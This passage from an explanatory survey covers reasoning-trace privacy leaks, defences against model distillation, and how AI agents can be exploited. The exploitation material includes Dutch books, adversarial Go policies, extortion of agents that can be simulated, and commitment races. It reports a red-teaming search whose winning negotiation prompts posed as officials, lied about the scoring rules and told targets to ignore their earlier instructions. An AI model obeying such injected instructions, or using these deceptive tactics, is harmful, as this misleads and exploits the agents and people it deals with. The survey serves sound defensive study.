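These figures come from a competitor of the accused companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved. Some exchanges also produced no reasoning to copy. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. But others have made similar claims. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

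US security agencies went further. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

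### Private data in the reasoning

A model that handles personal data may keep it out of its answer but repeat it in its reasoning. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) studied models acting as personal assistants and found that their reasoning frequently contained sensitive user data, which an attacker could extract with a prompt injection. When the researchers had the models reason for longer, the models became more cautious in their answers but leaked more in their reasoning.

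*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports similar results for confidential records about other people. In models from four families, between 3% and 49% of complete replies leaked protected information only in the reasoning. With reasoning turned on, leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in either the answer or the reasoning. Leaks in Apertus 8B's answers rose from 69% to 79%. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning had no significant effect on reasoning-only leaks in any of them.

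The reasoning can also contain sensitive conclusions that nobody gave the model. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that can infer such conclusions by combining pieces of information from different tools. Across four models, reasoning lowered the rate of leaks in final answers only from 89.4% to 81.4%, and in some other cases the sensitive conclusion appeared only in the reasoning.

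### Why developers hide reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. GPT, Claude and Gemini models now generally give users a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic explains that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model, a practice called distillation. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) points out that distillation also gives developers a reason to hide token probabilities.

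A user who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning can't check every step, and if she finds a gap, she can't tell whether the model skipped something or the summary left it out. She usually pays for the hidden reasoning tokens too. Outside researchers can't repeat the privacy tests on a closed model without seeing its full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning keeps leaked personal data from ordinary users, but also makes such leaks harder for outsiders to discover.

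Leaving steps out of the answer as well would make copying harder, but Javaheri and colleagues note that it would also hurt honest users. A mathematician and a copier might ask for the same proof, and a proof with missing steps is less useful to both.

### Making text harder to learn from

Some researchers have tried to keep the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. Antidistillation sampling does this by changing the odds of each token. If z_i is the teacher's score for token i and T the temperature, the new probability is proportional to

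exp(z_i / T + λa_i),

where a_i estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The estimate comes from a small model that stands in for the copier's. The aim is to choose tokens that are still plausible to the teacher but mislead the student.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student. They applied the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students did worse immediately after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students trained on text protected at the two weaker levels performed almost as well as one trained on unprotected text. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still gained from the protected text. The strongest level did lasting damage to students,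 but mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

The teacher's reasoning may get worse even when its answers stay correct. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, nonsense tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples of reasoning that switches to another language when the question was in English. A developer who measured only the accuracy of the answers would miss these problems. PART, the defence proposed in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrites the reasoning afterwards so that it doesn't interfere with the answers. The paper reports that PART works against students with up to 32 billion parameters. However, *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that earlier tests of several defences didn't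 include students that adapt by giving more weight to the most useful examples.

Summaries may not protect much either. Javaheri and colleagues gave summaries and final answers to a weak model, which filled in plausible reasoning between them. This reconstructed reasoning only had to be useful for training, not match the original. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on it improved about as much as those trained on the full original reasoning. They also used the method to copy reasoning abilities from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Their reinforcement learning experiments used students with at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the much larger models rival companies would train. If the results do hold, withholding the full reasoning from users provides little protection.

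The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers. This wouldn't affect most customers, but anyone the developer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Developers can also try to stop copiers from getting the text at all. Anthropic bans accounts it links to copying and asks some users to prove their identity. It also limits changes to the earlier parts of a conversation, since such changes are a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. These measures leave more of the output intact for honest customers, but copiers can replace the accounts they lose. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

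## When can a known decision procedure be exploited?

An opponent can also profit from an AI agent without getting past its safeguards. If the agent follows a fixed rule, anyone who knows the rule can look for the most profitable response and can profit repeatedly from mistakes the agent makes regularly. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round and chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so she makes an average of 10 cents a round until someone changes the program.

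Game theorists call this weakness exploitability. For an agent that follows the rule π, it is

max_φ u(φ, π) − v,

where u(φ, π) is the opponent's average payoff from strategy φ, and v is what she would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so the program's exploitability is 10 cents a round. The opponent doesn't need to read the code to find this out, because she could watch a few hundred rounds and count. People have such patterns too. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite an online program that predicts people's moves from past rounds. By October 2020, after about 2.2 million rounds, it reportedly had 61% more wins than losses.

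### Preferences that run in a circle

A money pump exploits an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. For example, suppose an agent owns laptop A, prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 for each improvement. A trader sells it B in exchange for A and $1, then C, then A again, each on the same terms. The agent has paid $3 and owns the laptop it started with. After 100 circuits it has paid $300. The trader could have learned everything she needed by asking the agent which laptop it preferred in each of three pairs.

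An agent that keeps a record of its trades could notice that it is trading in a circle and stop. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no such record unless its developer supplies one. If the agent's preferences are consistent, so that preferring C to B and B to A means preferring C to A, the trader can't start the money pump.

A shopping agent could have circular preferences without anyone intending it. For example, it might favour whichever product comes first on the page strongly enough to pay $1 more for it. A trader could list B first to sell it B, then list A first to sell it A again. A real shop would more likely use the bias once per customer, by putting its most profitable product at the top.

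### A sale that loses the buyer money

Consistent preferences don't prevent every loss, because an agent also needs a rule for choosing when someone else has predicted its choice. Philosophers disagree about what this rule should be. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges each option by what choosing it would cause, while one that follows evidential decision theory judges each option by what it would expect to happen given that it had chosen that option.

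The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted the agent would take only that box; otherwise, she has left it empty. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is in them, and usually leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box and usually leaves with $1 million. Defenders of the causal theory reply that their agent made the best of a worse situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case in which a causal agent would choose to lose money even though it could walk away at no cost.

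In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both sides know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it holds the money, so the average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A buyer that follows causal decision theory buys anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities it gives, before deciding, to the seller having predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, these two chances add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box must therefore have a chance of 50% or more, which makes it worth at least

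0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

to the buyer. This calculation leaves out the fact that choosing a box is evidence that the seller predicted that choice. Once the buyer has paid, it takes this evidence into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can also profit from much weaker predictions. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

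Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. The pair of offers is a Dutch book because the buyer is certain to lose money, though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

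### Randomising, hesitating and refusing

One defence is for the buyer to pick a box by tossing a fair coin. The seller can then only guess the result, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average. But ordinary causal decision theory never prefers the coin toss, because a random choice can't have a higher expected value than the better-looking box. The buyer might toss a coin only to break a tie. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then lose the buyer money, so the buyer would go back to choosing a box itself.

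The defence is even weaker for software. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. To be unpredictable to her, the program would need a source of randomness that she can't read, like the one the rock-paper-scissors robot uses to draw its moves.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* defends a version of causal decision theory in which an option must still look best when the buyer chooses it. Buying box 1 fails this test because by then the buyer expects box 1 to be empty. Buying nothing also fails, because the buyer would then expect both boxes to be full. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable, but Schwarz thinks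 buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

Schwarz finds a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a $100 debt in the box before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to keep A, then A is probably empty and B probably holds $100, so swapping looks $40 better after the fee. If it expects to swap, then B is probably empty and A probably holds the debt, so swapping still looks $40 better. The agent therefore pays $60 for an empty box, while an agent that never swaps breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor fills the boxes differently for the two agents, as in Newcomb's problem. That may show that the theory isn't irrational,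 but the owner of an agent that kept losing $60 would still want a different agent.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that causal reasoning can produce randomness by itself. Neal considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right. Whenever the agent leans towards one choice, that is evidence that the other would pay more, so the agent keeps changing its mind until a timer stops it at an unknown moment. The final choice is in effect random, and Neal concludes that banning randomisation here amounts to banning causal decision theory. If the agent is a person, predicting the choice would require simulating the whole person, including stray thoughts. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the two-box sale. Even if it does, it applies better to people than to programs, because someone with a copy of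 a program and all its inputs can reproduce every change of mind.

The buyer could also plan ahead. An agent that decides on Monday what to do on both days, and sticks to its plan, won't pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better. Software might be able to enforce such a plan by changing its own code. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where an agent that follows causal decision theory would choose to overwrite its source code. But planning doesn't help in the single sale, which involves only one decision, so the buyer still loses 25 cents on average.

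Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another version of the theory, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set, box 1 is probably empty, and in another, box 2 is. The buyer judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so it buys neither, although it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For an agent that others can read, this is safer than tossing a coin because it works even if the seller knows the rule. But such a cautious agent would probably turn down some good offers too.

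Some philosophers doubt that such examples should decide between theories. Abram, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, agrees that causal decision theory is open to a Dutch book but asks how special a status such arguments should have. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility. Since causal decision theory is one version of expected utility maximisation, they think it would be odd to ignore Dutch books when assessing it. Someone who deploys an agent has a simpler reason to care, because a seller who can predict the agent has an incentive to set up the sale.

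### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

These arguments are about agents that follow a theory exactly. With a trained system, an opponent has to find its mistakes by experiment. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary had grey-box access, which let it run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output. When it planned ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, whereas KataGo had learned by playing against itself. It started with early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

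The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing each move without looking ahead. Training the opponent took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule to stop this and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

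This second opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, despite using less than 14% as much computation in training. Much more search helped KataGo only partly, and the opponent still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move. Yet the opponent lost to human amateurs, so it was clearly winning by exploiting particular mistakes, not by playing better Go. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

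KataGo's developer then began training it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each, again with grey-box access. For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. The table shows how often the new opponents won and how many steps of search the defended program used per move.

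| Defence | Search steps per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence won only 4% when the program used 4,096 steps. The program also beat nearly every attacker it had trained against. But the new opponents still took far less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one with the 91% win rate used 6% as much as its target, and the one with the 81% win rate used less than 5%.

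Most of the successful new attacks still involved capturing a ring of stones, with differences in its size, position or contents that a human player would find easy to handle. The programs seem to have learned to defend against particular rings without learning the danger of rings in general. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. But a developer has to prepare for every attack that someone might find, because a single one that works against the finished program is enough for an opponent.

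### Searching for whatever pays

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to language models that bargain with each other. Unlike in Go, both sides in a negotiation can gain, and either can say almost anything.

In the main game, two agents have up to ten turns to split 100 points. Each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves a surplus of 40 points, and an even split gives each agent 20 after costs. If they don't agree, both get zero, so an agent should never accept less than 30 of the 100 points.

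The attacker is GPT-5.2 with a prompt that tells it how to negotiate. The search generates three variants of each prompt, plays each variant against the target several times and keeps the four with the highest average profit. It repeats this for five rounds, testing at most 60 variants if it starts with four prompts. The search needs only black-box access to the target, and it works without labels for successful attacks or a description of the weakness to look for. The researchers then played the best prompt against the same target in 20 new games. The table shows average surplus in points.

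| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search | Target, after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B ended up accepting 5 points when its costs were 30. GPT-5.2 seems to have done much better, but mainly because it sometimes refused to deal. Every deal creates 40 points of surplus, and its 20 games averaged only 26, which implies that it agreed to a deal in 13 of them. In those 13 games the attacker averaged about 60 points, nearly as much as it took from the weakest targets. The attacker's average surplus across all 20 games is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 53.

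The search worked in other games too. In one, two agents could fund a project that cost 100 points and was worth 70 to each of them. After the search, the attacker's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B was 70, which means the attacker paid nothing and the target paid the full 100 points. In a sale where the seller's cost was 40, GPT-OSS-120B sold for about 20 on average.

Some of the tactics in the winning prompts were ordinary bargaining, such as extreme opening offers and false urgency. In others, the attacker posed as an official or made false claims about how the game calculated its scores. Wang, Politi and colleagues stress that the attacker mostly used negotiation tactics, not jailbreaks, but several groups of messages also told the target to ignore its earlier instructions. The target therefore lost partly because it bargained badly and partly because it believed its opponent about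 the rules. A developer could address the second problem by having the agent take the rules only from a source the opponent can't write to.

To protect the targets, the researchers gave each one records of its worst games, had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the list to its prompt. Every target then made a positive average surplus against the same attacker, but none got back to the 20 points of an even split. The more important test is against attackers optimised again after the rules were added, because in Go, defences that stopped a known attack often failed against a newly trained one. On that test, the paper offers only preliminary evidence, without figures, that the targets held up in most settings.

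### Knowing what a partner wants

Information about an agent does not always help the other side to exploit it, as Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had randomly chosen preferences. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked list of what the other wanted, with advice on how to use it to their advantage. The table shows average results from 100 negotiations of each kind, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

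| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be partly chance, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

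The agents did understand the information, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But the sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan each offer as a trade, naming something to give and something to demand. This didn't make the agreements more efficient, and when both agents had the list, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

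The two studies are compatible because their attackers worked under different conditions. In *Profit is the Red Team*, the search tried many approaches on the same target and kept the profitable ones, so the attacker didn't have to work out why a tactic succeeded. Cosentino and colleagues' agents got a list and one negotiation to use it in, with no chance to learn from earlier attempts. They might have done better with the same kind of search, but the study didn't test this.

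The list also described the partner's preferences, not its decision procedure. Those preferences were consistent, so nobody could have used them to run a money pump. To exploit the partner, an agent would have needed to know how it reacts to offers, including where it makes mistakes. Cosentino and colleagues found one likely mistake. The final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. A seller who knew this could start with a very high price, much as the attackers in *Profit is the Red Team* opened with extreme demands. But the researchers didn't set the opening prices, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a seller would gain.

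Sellers may also be able to exploit agents that shop for consumers. Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2025 study of automated negotiations in consumer markets in which agents exceeded their budgets and accepted unreasonable deals. A seller could look for the wording that most often causes such errors, but in a live market each failed attempt could lose her a sale, and the platform might notice her experiments. If she can run the buyer's model herself, she can experiment in private and learn in advance which offers or threats work on it.

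## When can an agent that can be simulated be extorted?

Someone who can run a copy of an agent can test threats on it as well as offers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. This is extortion because, to gain a concession, she threatens a harm she wouldn't otherwise want to cause.

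### Extortion and trade

A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while extortion leaves the victim worse off. If Alice and Bob had never dealt with each other, each would have $10,000. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and Alice has $11,000, so the payment is extortion. It looks like a trade only when compared with what happens if Alice presses the button, which leaves Bob with nothing and Alice with $9,500. The essay suggests defining the default as what each side would do if it were simply pursuing its own interests.

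By this test, a bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying isn't extorting anyone, since it would want the house anyway to recover its money. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses this example to warn that an agent that ignored everything that looked like a threat would soon be in trouble. Other cases are harder to classify. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a selfish bystander would otherwise walk past, yet most people are better off with the law. A developer who wants an agent to resist extortion therefore has to give it a way to work out what the other side would have done by default.

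### What a simulation is worth to an extortionist

The following figures are invented for illustration. An extortionist gains 60 if the victim concedes. If the victim refuses, carrying out the threat costs him 20. One agent in five would concede. If he threatens agents without knowing which ones would concede, his average result is

0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4,

so he does better to leave them all alone. Now suppose that for a cost of 2 he can run a copy of each agent and see how it responds. He then threatens only the agents that would concede, and his average result is

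0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10.

Simulation has made extortion profitable. It also spares the agents that visibly refuse, because threatening them would only cost him money.

More generally, if a threat gains G, costs C to carry out and succeeds against a share q of agents, blind threats pay when

q > C / (G + C),

which is 25% here. If a simulation costs s, threats based on simulation pay when q > s / G, or about 3.3%. Whether a simulator makes things better or worse for the victims depends on how many of them concede. At 20%, it exposes the agents that concede to threats that nobody would otherwise have made. At 30%, blind threats would earn 4 on average, so an extortionist without a simulator would threaten everyone and harm the 70% who refused. Giving him a simulator would protect those agents.

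The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it predicts each agent's response correctly 90% of the time, the extortionist threatens 18% of all agents successfully and another 8% unsuccessfully, and still earns 7.2 on average. But one in ten of the agents that refuse now suffers the harm.

These calculations assume that he carries out his threats, although by then he has nothing to gain from spending the 20. If victims expected him to back down, none of them would concede, so he needs a way to commit. He could give the job to a program that carries out the threat automatically and show the victim the code, which means that an extortionist may want to be legible too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the related point that ransomware would be more effective if the hacker could credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

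Threats are less profitable against a victim who can strike back. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500 instead of $500. By the formula above, the threat is profitable only if Bob is more than 71% likely to concede, up from 33%.

### Who loses when simulation is possible

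Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit only the simulator in a zero-sum game, however much simulating reduces the simulator's payoff. In one of their examples, both players pick a number. The guesser wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With ten numbers, the other player wins nine times out of ten, gaining 0.8 per round on average. If the guesser can simulate her with no reduction in payoff, she loses 1 every round. Like the rock-paper-scissors robot, she could protect herself with her own source of randomness.

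In other games, simulation makes both sides worse off. Suppose two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100, and one of them will protect the profits with a four-letter password. If her partner guesses it, he ends up with 200 and she with −10, but a wrong guess sends him to jail and leaves him with −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he won't try, and she can safely work with him. If he can easily simulate her choice of password, he will learn it and take the money. She expects this and never agrees to the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

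The ability to simulate an agent can also hurt only the one who has it. In the game between a reader and an agent that plays Left or Right, the reader gets 2 if he can't look at the agent's program and 1 if he can. He can't avoid this loss by choosing not to look, because a designer who expects him to look will already have written a program that plays Right. When looking is free, the outcome that gives him 2 is still an equilibrium, but it is fragile. Even a small chance that the agent will play Right by mistake makes looking worthwhile. If someone pays him to look, that equilibrium disappears. To get 2 reliably, he would have to give up the ability to look and make sure the designer knew it.

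Something similar happens in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Without randomisation, the game has two stable outcomes, with a different driver swerving in each. If one driver always simulates the other, only the outcome that favours the simulated driver remains. The simulator sees that the other driver's program drives straight on, so he swerves. Kovařík and colleagues note that the same applies to games about threats. Whether the simulator is worse off depends on which outcome the players would have reached without simulation.

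Kovařík and colleagues' model leaves out an important part of extortion, which is carrying out a threat at a loss. It assumes that once the simulator knows what the other player will do, it always makes the reply that is best for itself. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The results support refusing an extortionist who would back down, but they don't cover one who has committed to carrying out the threat.

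### Visible refusal

The case for refusing is that it changes which threats people make. Suppose the threat in the earlier illustration would harm the victim by 100, and the simulation is 90% accurate. The extortionist threatens 90% of the agents that would concede, and each pays 60, so they lose 54 on average. He threatens only 10% of the agents that would refuse, so they lose 10 on average. If the harm is H, the demand is D and the simulation has accuracy a, refusing is the better policy when

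a > H / (H + D).

With these figures, refusing is better than paying only if the simulation is more than 62.5% accurate. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the simulation would have to be more than 94% accurate. The case for refusing is therefore weaker when a small payment would prevent a catastrophe, because even a rare mistake by the extortionist would then do great harm.

People and governments already try to show that they won't give in to extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the public US policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. Announcing the policy makes it more believable, because the government would lose credibility by breaking it. An agent that others can simulate doesn't need a reputation for refusing, since an extortionist can simulate it to check whether it would give in. But an extortionist who doesn't check may threaten it anyway.

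Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that refusing is irrational once the threat has arrived. Under functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should consider what would follow if its decision rule recommended a given choice, including the effect on anyone who predicts it. Suppose a blackmailer knows something that would ruin you and wants $1 to keep quiet. Under the theory, you shouldn't pay, because someone who wouldn't pay probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are already being blackmailed and can only choose between losing $1 and being ruined. Schwarz also assumes that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation.

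Defenders of refusal reply that one should judge the rule by how its followers do overall, including the threats they never receive. Schwarz accepts that known refusers are less likely to face blackmail, and that an engineer designing an agent should consider this. But Schwarz points out that the best rule depends on the environment, since someone might equally punish agents for following functional decision theory. Schwarz also concedes that neither side can prove its view of the $1 case from neutral premises.

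An AI developer is in the engineer's position, because she chooses the agent's rule before anyone has threatened it. Schwarz's objection therefore has less force against building an agent that refuses than against a person who refuses when already facing ruin. But the agent has to still refuse when a threat arrives. If it would reconsider and pay, as an agent that follows causal decision theory would, anyone simulating it would see this and could extort it.

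Schwarz suggests getting the same protection by changing what the agent wants. A sufficiently proud or vengeful agent would rather expose the blackmailer than pay, so refusing is rational for it. An extortionist who runs a copy of the agent sees it refuse, whatever its reason. However, a developer might not want an agent that also acts on its pride in situations unrelated to blackmail.

Refusal can protect other agents too. In the illustration, simulating agents is no longer worthwhile for the extorter when fewer than one in 30 would concede, so if nearly everyone refuses, even the few who would concede are safe. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, because most agents benefit from them but each would prefer that others bear the burden.

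None of this works unless the extortionist responds to what he sees. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that the two sides face much the same problem. Each wants to commit to a course regardless of what the other does. The victim would commit to refusing so that the extortionist gives up, and the extortionist would commit to threatening so that the victim gives in. If both commit, the extortionist carries out the threat and both lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

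An agent that can predict its opponent may be at a disadvantage if the opponent can't predict it. Suppose an AI system can predict a person who can't predict it. If the person is determined to carry out a threat, the system will know and may concede. The person can't foresee whether the system would refuse, so the prospect of a refusal doesn't deter them. As in Chicken, the predictable side has in effect moved first.

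### Commitment races

If moving first is an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what might happen between agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to any credible threat unless the damage to its reputation would be too great. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does. In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

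A commitment counts as "first" here if the other agent learns of it before making its own, whether it was made long ago or will only be made later. The other agent then has to take it as given. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it has learned much about the others, but an agent that knows little is likely to choose its commitments badly.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, which they define as demanding more than a fair share. One calculates fair shares with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 100 to divide, but one of them can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 33 to the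 one with the limit and 67 to the other. If each has committed to the formula that favours it, their demands add up to 117. Each then sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war although both were trying to be fair.

One objection is that people rarely get into such fights. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, which others could read to check that it wasn't bluffing. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it, and isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

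*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible "arms race" in commitments between people's AI assistants. If two people want to go to different restaurants, the one whose assistant commits first gets their choice. The report gives a more worrying example, in which elected representatives use such assistants to decide how to spend public money.

Governments have already built automatic commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A threat like this is most credible when nobody can call it off, but that also makes a false alarm very dangerous. Giving people a chance to intervene may not be enough to prevent mistakes. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its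 operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

One possible remedy is to let agents revise commitments they made in ignorance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that choose a policy in advance and stick to it whatever they later learn. It proposes letting such an agent reconsider when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. This could undo some early mistakes, though an extortionist might try to exploit the exception by presenting a threat as something new. Agents could also avoid conflict if they all arrived at the same idea of fairness, but *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* reports no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would.

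### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Agents that disagree about fairness could still reach a deal most of the time. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10 and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who knows she will accept any offer will offer her $1. She can prevent this by rejecting everything below $5, but then a stubborn or mistaken proposer who offers less will leave both with nothing.

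*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a rule, which it credits to Yudkowsky, of accepting unfair offers at random. If the offer is x dollars and x is below 5, she accepts with a probability just under

5 / (10 − x).

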